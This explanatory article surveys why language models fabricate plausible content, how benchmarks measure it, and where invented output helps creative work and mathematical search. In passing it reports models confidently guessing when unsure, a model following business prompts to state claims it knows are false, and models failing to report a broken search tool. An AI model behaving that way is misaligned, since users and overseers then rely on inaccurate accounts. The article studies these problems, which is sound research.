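# Plausible fabrication by language models: creative uses, false content, altered records and safeguards

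## What plausible fabrication is and why language models do it

Given a question or the opening of a document, a language model produces a likely continuation piece by piece, and the result is fluent and specific whether or not it is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different title and university, and none got the title or year right.

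Plausible fabrication is fluent, specific text that has no basis in fact, or in the source the model received, but reads as if it does. When a model presents such text as true, the usual technical term is hallucination. The same fluency helps people draft stories, reword paragraphs and look for ideas. It also puts invented facts into medical notes, court filings and edited documents, and makes deliberate deception easier. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Confabulation* that making things up may be closely tied to the ability to tell a coherent story. If so, the benefit and the harm come from the same property, and reducing one would also reduce the other to some extent. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what counts as fabrication and what causes it.

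### Fiction, conjecture and false assertion

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses a made-up sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. In a short story, this sentence is fiction, which makes no claim to truth and misleads nobody. If an investigator tracing Wilkins's movements writes it in their notes, it is a conjecture that someone still has to check with the restaurant. In a signed witness statement, it is an assertion, and it is false if the lunch never happened.

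The same words can appear in all three settings, but the setting determines whether they are offered as true. The model's only information about the setting is what the prompt contains. A sentence can also change settings after the model produces it, as when someone pastes a brainstormed idea into a report. Only falsehoods presented as true count as hallucination. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this in an aside, writing that training should remove confident falsehoods except where they are appropriate, such as when a user asks for fiction.

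A factual error is a false statement about the world. A faithfulness error is a statement that departs from the source the model was told to summarise, copy or edit, whether or not it is true of the world. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the same distinction, following an earlier survey. If a doctor never mentions allergies during a consultation and the draft note reads "no known allergies", the note contains a faithfulness error, even though the patient may well have none. Someone with no medical knowledge could find this error by checking the note against the recording, whereas finding a wrong birthday requires some access to the facts. A faithfulness error is a silent alteration if it changes the content of a record, nobody asked for the change and nothing flags it.

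Published error rates combine fabrications with other kinds of wrong answers, such as common human misconceptions that models picked up from their training text. They can also include correct answers that a grader marked wrong because the list of accepted answers left them out. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* raises this grading problem about its own experiments.

Researchers disagree about what to call plausible fabrication. Both "hallucination" and "confabulation" come from psychiatry. Sui and colleagues collect the reasons for preferring "confabulation": "hallucination" suggests that software has sensory experiences, and it may offend people who live with mental illness. Clinically, confabulation means producing a false memory without intent to deceive, and healthy people do it too. But the word still compares a program to a patient. Many authors use the two terms interchangeably,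 and "hallucination" remains standard in benchmarks and developers' documents.

### How training leads to fabrication

Developers train a language model in two stages. The first, pretraining, produces a base model from an enormous body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, a program draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In the second stage, post-training, developers use human ratings, example dialogues and graded tasks to adjust the base model so that it follows instructions and answers questions.

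Pretraining doesn't label sentences as true or false. After the word "tuna", both "sandwich" and "salad" are good predictions, and a phone keyboard is right to offer them. But if the same model writes whole sentences about who ate what on which day, nearly all of them will be false, because there are far more possible lunches than actual ones. Both papers reject, as a statistical explanation, the theory that models fabricate because they write word by word and reach a point where no true continuation fits. Any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-token probabilities, so the problem comes from fitting the distribution of language.

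Kalai and Vempala turn the point about lunches into a theorem. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays and meals, which no rule predicts. The sum of two numbers is instead a systematic fact, because a model can learn the rule. If an arbitrary fact is missing from the training data, a model cannot distinguish the true version from the false ones.

An estimator developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates how much of what people say concerns facts missing from the training data. That share is about equal to the share of observations in the data that concern facts appearing there exactly once. For example, if a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, she should expect about a fifth of her next sightings to be of species new to her.

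The other ingredient is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. A language model is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability turn up in natural text about that often. Such a model has to reserve for unseen facts roughly the share of probability they have in real language. It cannot tell which unseen claims are true, so it spreads that share over true and false ones alike, and the false ones are far more numerous. The bound, which holds for at least 99% of training sets, is:

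> hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and the monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. The proof assumes error-free training text, at most one fact per document, and unseen claims that are on average equally likely to be true. If half of all posts about lunches describe a lunch that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes.

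For birthdays this version is useless. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the third term comes to 300/364, or 0.82, which wipes out any realistic floor. The 2025 paper has a tighter bound for questions with a single correct answer, and it counts "I don't know" as a valid response. It also holds with at least 99% probability:

> error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

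N is the number of training examples, E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures miscalibration. The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N.

If a model is trained on 100 million statements that each give somebody's birthday, and 20 million of them concern people who appear only once, the singleton rate is 0.20. The term 2/E is 2/364, or about 0.005. The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.4, so the next term is about 145 divided by 10,000, or 0.015. With perfect calibration, δ is zero, and the base model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only a million statements and the same share of singletons, the third term grows to 0.12 and the lower bound drops below 8%. The theorem also shows that, for the 100 million statements, some procedure yields a calibrated model with an error rate of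 at most about 20.1%, so the lower bound cannot be raised much. Kalai and colleagues give the result in round numbers: if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of them.

They derive this from a more general relation between generating valid text and recognising it. The recognition task uses an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, and labels a statement valid when the model's probability for it exceeds a set threshold. The model's error rate when it generates text is at least about twice its error rate on this task, minus corrections for miscalibration and for the ratio of valid to invalid answers. The relation also covers errors unrelated to rare facts, such as those that come from a poor model. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a better model that works through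 intermediate steps before answering, avoids the error by spelling out the word and finds one.

The lower bound on hallucination for arbitrary facts applies only to calibrated base models, as the papers acknowledge. A program that holds a fixed list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. The bound does not constrain it because it is badly calibrated as a model of language (δ is large). Post-training moves real models some way in that direction. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterwards. A finished product can therefore always abstain, meaning decline to answer or say it does not know, whatever the statistics of its training data. It can also look facts up. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents and places them in the model's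 input before it answers, so the fact no longer has to come from training.

Other gaps in the theorem matter more for the harms people complain about. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references to articles and books, because most publications appear many times in a large body of text. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. They also find no clear argument that faithfulness errors must occur, since a system that has the source can check its output against it and discard what fails. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an invented line in a medical note or a changed figure in an edited contract. *Innovation* (2026) points out that even where the theorem applies, one version of the bound becomes empty once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

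The theory therefore only partly supports the idea of a single property. A base model uses the same process to invent a lunch for a story and a false one for a witness statement. Once a system can abstain or consult a source, these proofs do not rule out its inventing the story's lunch without fabricating the witness's, although theorists describe a related trade-off between avoiding invalid output and covering the full range of valid output.

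### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that finished models do not abstain more often because of how they are tested. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, so guessing is always better than abstaining, as it is for students whose exams are marked this way. On this account, developers who tune their models for high scores on such tests end up with models that also guess outside them.

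"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten widely used evaluations. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which tests software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. The paper argues that adding a specialised hallucination test would change little while the scores developers compete on still reward bluffing. It proposes instead that the main tests deduct points for wrong answers.

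This argument about incentives establishes that guessing raises scores on such tests, but it does not measure how much of any particular model's fabrication the tests have caused. Developers who care about honesty can train against this incentive, and some do. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, finds that all six of its models usually say so when they cannot answer a factual question correctly. Most of the open models in the comparison, and two of the three frontier models, answered almost every such question with a guess. The comparison is the developer's own, but the differences between models suggest that training can change how often they guess.

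### How often the strongest models fabricate

The most useful independent figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision of a benchmark of difficult factual questions in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Artificial Analysis, the AI testing company behind the benchmark, calls it a measure of factual recall but does not state on its results page whether the models could search the web. The company defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. A rate of 50% therefore means that a model gave a wrong answer half the times it failed to give the right one, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

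By early November 2026 the lowest rate on this test was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 had 46.

The following estimates assume that the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, or about two thirds of those it failed to get right. Carbon got about 59% right and only about 5% wrong, and left most of the rest unanswered. A test that counts only correct answers would put Fable 5.1 nine points ahead, but Carbon looks safer for somebody who cannot check the answers.

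When Artificial Analysis (2025) published the first results in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they were right barely more often than wrong. Over a year, the leading score has risen to 54, on a question set from which the testers had removed the items that models found too easy.

Improvement has not been steady across releases. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 raised its overall result on the benchmark by 7 points over Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic also reported that on closed-book questions, which a model must answer without looking anything up, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5. It gave more correct and more incorrect answers,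 for a slightly lower net score. An earlier model in the line, Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026, was more cautious. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of that model's test results, reports that it was wrong on 12.1% of questions and "unsure" on 55.2% in ECLeKTic, a multilingual factual test it took without search.

OpenAI's figures are harder to use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on real ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially error-prone, so the rates do not carry over to ordinary use. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the card gives "barely any details" about the hallucination benchmark, not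 even the number of test items. A separate experiment gave the models tasks that call for a web search while the search tool was broken, and counted how often the final message failed to mention the problem. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's.

The wording of a question also affects how often models fabricate. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about terms and entities that do not exist. The models hallucinated in 16.2% of cases when asked whether the thing existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant, which takes its existence for granted. The six main models were open models well short of the late-2026 frontier, and their hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. The models that most often declined to explain imaginary terms also tended to decline to explain real ones, so a low rate can partly reflect a general reluctance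 to answer.

### Misuse and malfunction

Writers on AI often call an ability dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The label fits deliberate deception, because a model that can write a convincing monologue for a nurse in a play can also write a convincing fake testimonial from a nurse. In both cases the ability works as designed, and the user gets what they asked for. Misuse of this ability includes disinformation, which is false content spread with intent to deceive, and inauthentic text, which is machine-written text presented as the words of a person who did not write it.

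An invented allergy in a medical note, by contrast, is a malfunction. The doctor was using the model for a beneficial purpose, and it produced an error that nobody wanted. Calling this the dark side of a dual-use ability makes it sound like a necessary tradeoff for something valuable, when checking the note against the recording might have removed the error without disadvantaging anyone. If the doctor believes the note and passes it on, the result is misinformation, which is false content spread without intent to deceive.

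The remedies for misuse and malfunction hardly overlap. To counter misuse, a developer can train a model to refuse and watch for abusive accounts, and a legislature can punish the deceiver. To counter malfunction, it helps to have a source to check against, a model that abstains, and a reader with time to check. A model could still invent the allergy even if it refused every deceptive request, and eliminating hallucination would not stop it from writing lies on request. Those lies would perhaps be better, since accurate detail makes a lie more convincing. In the Astra card, OpenAI tests for factual errors separately from refusals and the "jailbreak" prompts that people design to get round them.

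Some cases fall between the two. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 follows system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, more often than other recent Claude models when they call for claims that seem to do little harm but that the model has the information to recognise as false. The business asked for the falsehood, so the model has done what the business wanted. The customer who reads the answer still has no more warning than the reader of a hallucination, and teaching the model more facts would not help, because it already had the information it needed.

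## Stories, brainstorming and search: where invented output is useful

Two papers from 2024 argued that hallucination can be useful, though there was little experimental evidence at the time. Most controlled studies since then have measured only what people produce when they write or do research with a model's suggestions.

### Two early arguments for hallucination

Sui and colleagues compared accurate and hallucinated replies in three collections of dialogues. In FaithDial, people wrote the replies in conversations about Wikipedia topics, and annotators later marked the ones they considered hallucinated. HaluEval pairs false replies from ChatGPT with correct ones. BEGIN mixes replies by people and by older models such as GPT-2.

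To measure how story-like each reply was, the researchers trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had sorted into stories and other text. A reply's "narrativity" is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is a story. Hallucinated replies scored higher on average than non-hallucinated ones in all three collections: 0.620 against 0.518 in FaithDial, 0.658 against 0.561 in BEGIN, and 0.655 against 0.638 in HaluEval.

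This only weakly supports a claim about language models. The FaithDial result shows that people tell more stories when they hallucinate, as the annotators defined it. In HaluEval, the only collection where a chatbot wrote all the false replies, the gap is about a tenth of a standard deviation. A story-like reply also isn't necessarily a good one. More story-like replies scored higher on an automatic measure of coherence, but the relationship explained almost none of the variation (a pseudo-R² of 0.004). No readers judged whether the hallucinated replies were better, and Sui and colleagues call the work a preliminary exploration.

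*A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) used two historical examples to argue that hallucination can be useful. Astronomers once dismissed Copernicus's sun-centred system as a factual error, and Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by accident. But neither man benefited from a falsehood, since Copernicus was right that the Earth goes round the sun and Fleming accurately reported what he found.

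More helpfully, the survey divides creative work into two phases. Divergent creativity produces many different or unusual ideas, and convergent creativity reaches a solution that works within the constraints. In one experiment the survey describes, GPT-3 produced some surprisingly good new uses for everyday objects but could not filter out the impractical ones. Jiang and colleagues concede that research on the link between hallucination and creativity is limited. Later researchers tested the link more directly by making models more truthful and measuring the effect on their creativity.

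### Falsehood or variety?

The survey cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that hallucination and creativity are closely connected. In *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, Oliver Bown, who studies creative technology at the University of New South Wales, replied that people are rather good at being creative without getting their facts wrong. He describes creativity as a search that needs a way to generate possibilities and a way to evaluate them. The search is "blind" because nobody knows the answer in advance, but it can still be systematic, like a radar sweep for aircraft whose positions are unknown.

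On this view, a language model is a powerful generator, and the user has to evaluate its output. Bown gives two examples of what happens without that evaluation. He asked GPT-4 to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing, and it supplied a subtitle from a different paper. The subtitle would have been a reasonable suggestion for somebody choosing a title, but it was useless as a citation. In the other example, a supermarket's recipe app recommended an original drink, described as refreshing, whose ingredients would have produced chlorine gas.

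Bown grants that creativity may benefit from temporarily suspending disbelief. So it matters, for each example, whether the output would still be useful if everyone involved knew it was invented or unproven. If it would, it helped by giving people more possibilities to consider, and nobody needed to believe anything false.

In *Purposefully Induced Psychosis (PIP)*, Pilcher and Tütüncü (2025) tuned a small open model on 5,000 examples of surreal writing, including a description of what a supernova tastes like. They call the output hallucination, but its use is easy to justify because they tell users that it is fiction and propose a separate "factual mode" for everything else. Ten early users found it stimulating, but the project included no measurements, so it shows little about how much such output helps.

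### Writing stories with a model

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. They randomly split the writers into three groups: 95 worked alone, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories, at first without knowing which writers had been able to use AI.

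Stories by writers who could request one idea scored 5.4% higher for novelty and 3.7% higher for usefulness than stories by people working alone. Usefulness here meant suitability for the audience and the prospect of becoming a published book. With up to five ideas, the gains were 8.1% and 9.0%. Less creative writers got most of the benefit, and the most creative gained almost nothing. The researchers measured creativity by having writers list ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. With five ideas available, the less creative writers' stories were rated 10.7% more novel and up to 26.6% better written.

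Doshi and Hauser also converted each story into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close it was to the average of the other stories in its group. Access to AI left each writer better off but made the stories more alike. Similarity rose by 10.7% of the range of scores among unaided stories when one AI idea was available, and by 8.9% when five were.

No one in this experiment had to believe anything false, because GPT-4's ideas were fiction and the raters read the results as fiction. Choice probably helped the individual writers, since access to five ideas raised usefulness more than access to one. When a writer asks a model to reword an existing paragraph, however, the model has to preserve the paragraph's meaning.

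Other experiments also find less variety across a group. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis of six comparisons with 1,017 participants, found that people working with AI produced less varied ideas, by 0.86 standard deviations, or 0.66 without one outlying study. Research reviewed in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) suggests that different models also tend to give similar answers, so having writers use different products may not help much. Giving the AI a range of personas is more promising, judging by the title of *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025).

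It also matters who does the inventing. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone and, on a second day, another with ChatGPT 3.5, under one of three arrangements:

- The AI did everything from the first idea to the final edit, and the student could only accept or reject its work.
- The student thought up and outlined the story, and the AI drafted and edited it.
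- The student and the AI worked together throughout.

All three arrangements took about the same time. When the AI did everything, the change in quality from the first day to the second was 0.43 points worse, on a seven-point scale, than when student and AI worked together. Students were also less satisfied, and the stories were less varied in genre and content. The stories were rated less interesting than the same students' unaided work, but everyone wrote the unaided story first, so practice or fatigue may have affected that comparison. The model was old by 2026, and a current one might write better stories. Still, the arrangement that relied most on the model's inventions came last, which suggests that they were not the main source of value.

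### Research ideas before and after testing

A research idea has to be workable as well as interesting. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing to each write up one idea for a new way to prompt language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated ideas on the same topics, using related papers that the system retrieved. The team used a model to rewrite all the proposals in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them blind.

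The reviewers gave the model's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The human ideas may not have been the writers' best, since 37 of the 49 writers came up with theirs on the spot, and on average they placed it around the top 43% of their own past ideas. The model generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 were distinct. AI systems were also tested on separating the best-rated ideas from the worst-rated, and the most accurate one scored 53.3%, barely better than chance. Human reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time.

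The follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the model's ideas and 19 of the human ones. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. New reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10, before → after the work | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
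|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 4.91 → 4.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 | 4.83 → 4.78 | 4.60 → 3.97 |
| Model's ideas | 5.78 → 4.73 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas ended with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, the final differences were not statistically significant when each project counted once.

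Reviewers of the original proposals had often assumed that the experiments would succeed. Six of the model's proposals also included evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Excluding those six did not change the result.

A research proposal implies that its method will probably work. The first reviewers found this claim more believable in the model's proposals, but the experiments mostly did not support it. Here, plausible falsehoods made weak ideas look strong. The study covered one older model and one kind of research, so it doesn't show that current models have the same problem.

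### Letting a program reject the mistakes

Some ideas are much easier to test. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) named confabulation as an obstacle to using language models for scientific discovery. Their system, FunSearch, dealt with it by pairing a model with a program that evaluates its output.

One problem FunSearch worked on was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest possible set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. The model wrote programs for building such sets. *Materials science in the era of large language models* describes how a small validation program then checked whether each set was valid and how large it was, and how the model combined parts of the best programs into new ones. FunSearch improved on the best known results for important problems.

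AlphaEvolve, a later system from Google DeepMind, works in a similar way. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe the cycle:

1. A person writes instructions, a program to start from, and an evaluator that can score other programs.
2. The system selects some of the better programs found so far and puts them in the model's prompt.
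3. The model writes modified versions.
4. The evaluator runs each version and scores it.
5. The system adds the top-ranked correct versions to its database and returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49 when applied twice. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that across 54 sizes of matrix, AlphaEvolve matched the best known method in 38 cases and beat it in 14. Anyone can confirm that such a method works by doing the algebra, no matter how many bad ones the model wrote first.

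Proof checkers extend this approach to problems whose answer is a proof. In Lean, the checker most widely used for this work, a mathematician states a theorem in a formal language and the software verifies every step of a proposed proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used Lean to test five models on 68 conjectures from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Each model had one attempt per conjecture and a budget of $300.

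A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, and the other models settled none. Erdős and two colleagues had suspected that some networks could come extremely close to needing only two colours and still need infinitely many. Astra disproved this by showing that three colours are enough if a network is close enough to two-colourable. With further attempts and larger budgets, it settled five in all. In October 2026, OpenAI published a broad range of new results from an internal model, along with Lean proofs.

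### Why a high error rate can be tolerable

The 66 failed attempts in the main test cost about $300 each, or $19,800 together. The two successes cost $218 and $247. That makes $20,265 for two solutions, or about $10,100 each, even though 97% of the attempts failed. More generally:

> cost per success = (cost of producing a candidate + cost of checking it) ÷ share of candidates that succeed

At two successes in 68 candidates, one success takes 34 candidates on average. If a computer can check each candidate for ten cents, checking adds an average of $3.40 per success. The whole process can be cheap on more routine problems. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a system that searches for Lean proofs. Across 244 theorems, the system spent less than one cent per theorem on model use and called Lean about four or five times for each.

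Research ideas are far more expensive to check. The people who carried out the model's ideas for Si and colleagues spent an average of 93.7 hours. At $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, that comes to about $2,470 per idea. If one idea in 34 succeeded, checking would cost about $84,000 per success.

The check's reliability matters as much as the resources it uses. Suppose all 66 failures had been convincing but wrong proofs, and human referees caught 95% of them. They would have accepted about three wrong proofs along with the two correct ones, so most of the accepted proofs would have been wrong. A checker that never accepts a wrong proof avoids this problem, however often the model fails.

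Much of mathematics still relies on human checking. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems, gave several systems ten problems to answer in ordinary mathematical prose. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for a total of $36, but thirty experts spent two days grading the entries. The organisers introduced negative marks to discourage guessing. In another project, AI screened 700 conjectures that a database listed as open, and experts assessed what it found. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating the 13 finds as a success rate, partly because some were solutions already in the literature.

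In these searches, the model has to propose things that may be wrong, because nobody yet knows what is right. That part of the case for hallucination is sound. But the model doesn't have to present its proposals as true, and AlphaEvolve's wrong programs contribute nothing once the evaluator has rejected them. VERITAS does get some use out of mistakes, but only after Lean has identified them. It puts the failed attempts back into the prompt with Lean's error messages.

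Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. In January 2026 Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls this the first recognised case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem autonomously, with no earlier solution found. When a user first announced a proof, however, the problem's wording on the Erdős website was too vague to make clear what Erdős had meant. Lean would have accepted a valid proof of the wrong statement. For the later benchmark, software translated 18 of the 68 conjectures into Lean, and Bloom checked each translation against the original problem.

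## Whether making a model more truthful makes it less creative

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, tested three methods of reducing hallucination on open models and compared the models' creativity with and without them. They expected creativity to fall, as it should if invention and fabrication are the same property. One method mostly raised it, one lowered it slightly and one made little difference.

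### Three ways to reduce hallucination

Chain of Verification, or CoVe, makes a model check its own draft. The model writes an answer, then writes questions to test its claims. It answers those questions, turns the answers into recommendations and writes a final version. Asked for politicians born in New York, for example, a model might draft five names, ask where each person was born and drop the one for whom the answer is Boston. The method adds no outside information, so it depends on the model being more reliable on a narrow question than in a long passage.

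Decoding by Contrasting Layers, or DoLa, changes how a language model picks each token. The model passes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer determines the next token's probabilities. Software can also read a rougher prediction from an earlier layer. DoLa finds the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the last layer's, and favours the tokens whose probability rose most between the two.

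Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of Australia is". An early layer gives Sydney a probability of 40% and Canberra 10%, and the last layer gives Sydney 45% and Canberra 40%. Ordinary generation would pick Sydney slightly more often. DoLa favours tokens whose probability grows most between the two layers. Canberra's quadruples while Sydney's grows by only an eighth, so DoLa would pick Canberra about 78% of the time in a choice between the two. DoLa also excludes tokens that are very unlikely in the last layer, because otherwise it could favour a token whose probability had quadrupled but was still tiny.

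The third method was retrieval-augmented generation. The software searched a library of coding tutorials, documentation, code repositories and solved problems, and added the three best-matching passages to the prompt.

### What happened to creativity

The researchers used one coding test and one story test. The coding test, NeoCoder, contains 199 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, each with about 30 correct human solutions. The model solves each problem under a growing list of up to five restrictions on the techniques it may use. Its convergent creativity is the share of its programs that work and obey the restrictions. Its divergent creativity is the average share of a program's techniques that appear in none of the human solutions. A program that doesn't work can still score well on this measure.

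CS4 has 50 story instructions, each with between 7 and 39 requirements. GPT-4 writes a first story, and the model being tested revises it to meet the requirements. The convergent score multiplies the story's coherence by the share of requirements it meets. The divergent score measures how rarely the story repeats sequences of two, three and four words. In "the cat sat and the cat sat", four of the six two-word sequences are distinct, four of the five three-word sequences, and all four of the four-word sequences. The divergent score is the product of those shares, 0.53. It is a crude measure of creativity, because a list of random words with no repeats would score a perfect 1.

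| Change in divergent creativity | Coding | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe | Llama 1B: up to about +12.5%; Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B: +2% to +4%; Mistral 7B: −3% to +2% | Llama 1B and 8B: +5% to +8%; Mistral 7B: about +2% |
| DoLa | Mostly −0.5% to −2.5% | Llama 1B: down to about −8%; Llama 8B and Mistral 7B: −2% to −3% |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3%, depending on the model | Not tested, as stories have no obvious reference library |

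None of the methods had a consistent effect on convergent creativity. CoVe raised divergent scores while DoLa lowered them, which suggests that each method's side effects matter more than greater truthfulness itself.

Banerjee and colleagues think CoVe's questions may lead a model to consider alternatives instead of settling on its first idea. They did not isolate the effect of the questions, so a second draft of any kind might have helped as much. They suspect the retrieval results reflect a poor match between Codeforces problems, which are presented as little stories, and a library of technical tutorials.

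To investigate DoLa further, the researchers used simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether its program would score high on divergent creativity. The classifiers worked better on early layers than on late ones. DoLa subtracts an early layer's prediction, which may be why it lowers the divergent creativity score. The researchers then amplified the five layers most strongly linked to creativity and suppressed the five least linked to it. This raised divergent creativity in Llama and Qwen-Coder without lowering convergent creativity. They did not check whether the models also became less truthful.

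The researchers did not measure hallucination in any of these runs. The evidence that CoVe and DoLa make models more truthful comes from earlier work on other tasks, and it isn't clear what either method would correct in a short story. The models were also old and fairly small by the standards of late 2026, with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The smallest model showed the largest gain, and many of the other changes were differences of only one or two per cent between averages of three runs.

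### Scoring both on the same answer

In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 79 models the same 80 prompts and scored the answers for both imagination and hallucination. The newest models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, were more recent than any in the 2025 experiment, though newer models have since overtaken them.

Each prompt limits what the model may invent. It might supply a fact sheet for a story, a list of available tools for an improvised repair or a set of evidence for a new hypothesis. Software then gives each answer one score for novelty within those limits and another for unsupported invention. An unusual repair that uses the listed tools counts as imagination, while code that calls a nonexistent function counts as hallucination.

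Models that scored higher for imagination tended to score lower for hallucination, with an overall correlation of −0.41. Of 189 combinations of imagination type, hallucination type and scoring method, 23 showed a reliable link after statistical controls, and 22 of those links were negative. For example, models that wrote more original stories from a fact sheet added fewer unsupported details. On all 55 prompts where scores varied enough to test, the more imaginative answers contained less hallucination.

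Tang and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their conclusion that imagination is an "antidote" to hallucination, partly because of how they define imagination. An answer must respect the prompt's limits to score high on imagination, so some of the negative correlation with hallucination is built in. Seven of the 22 negative correlations come from a version of the scores that subtracts hallucination from imagination, which makes the correlation more negative. Six come from the version with the fewest such adjustments.

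General ability could also explain much of the pattern, since a better model may be both more imaginative and more accurate. Controlling for ability shrank the overall correlation to −0.09. The researchers object that their measure of ability includes imagination scores, and that all 22 negative links remained after the same control. But when two people rated the same answers, the correlation was only −0.14. The models also ran with their reasoning modes off.

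None of these figures, even the weakest, suggests that more imaginative models hallucinate more. The human raters also judged whether the prompt justified each piece of unsupported content. They accepted about a fifth of it, with little difference between types of hallucination, so no type stood out as useful. This comparison between models cannot show what happens when a developer makes one model more truthful. The 2025 experiment did change individual models, but it measured only their creativity.

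### Generating from examples

Mathematicians have instead asked whether every possible system must narrow its range of output to avoid errors. A generator's breadth is how much of the range of valid outputs it can produce, and the loss of breadth is called mode collapse. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, give the extreme example of a model that can only output "I am a language model", which never hallucinates but has almost no breadth.

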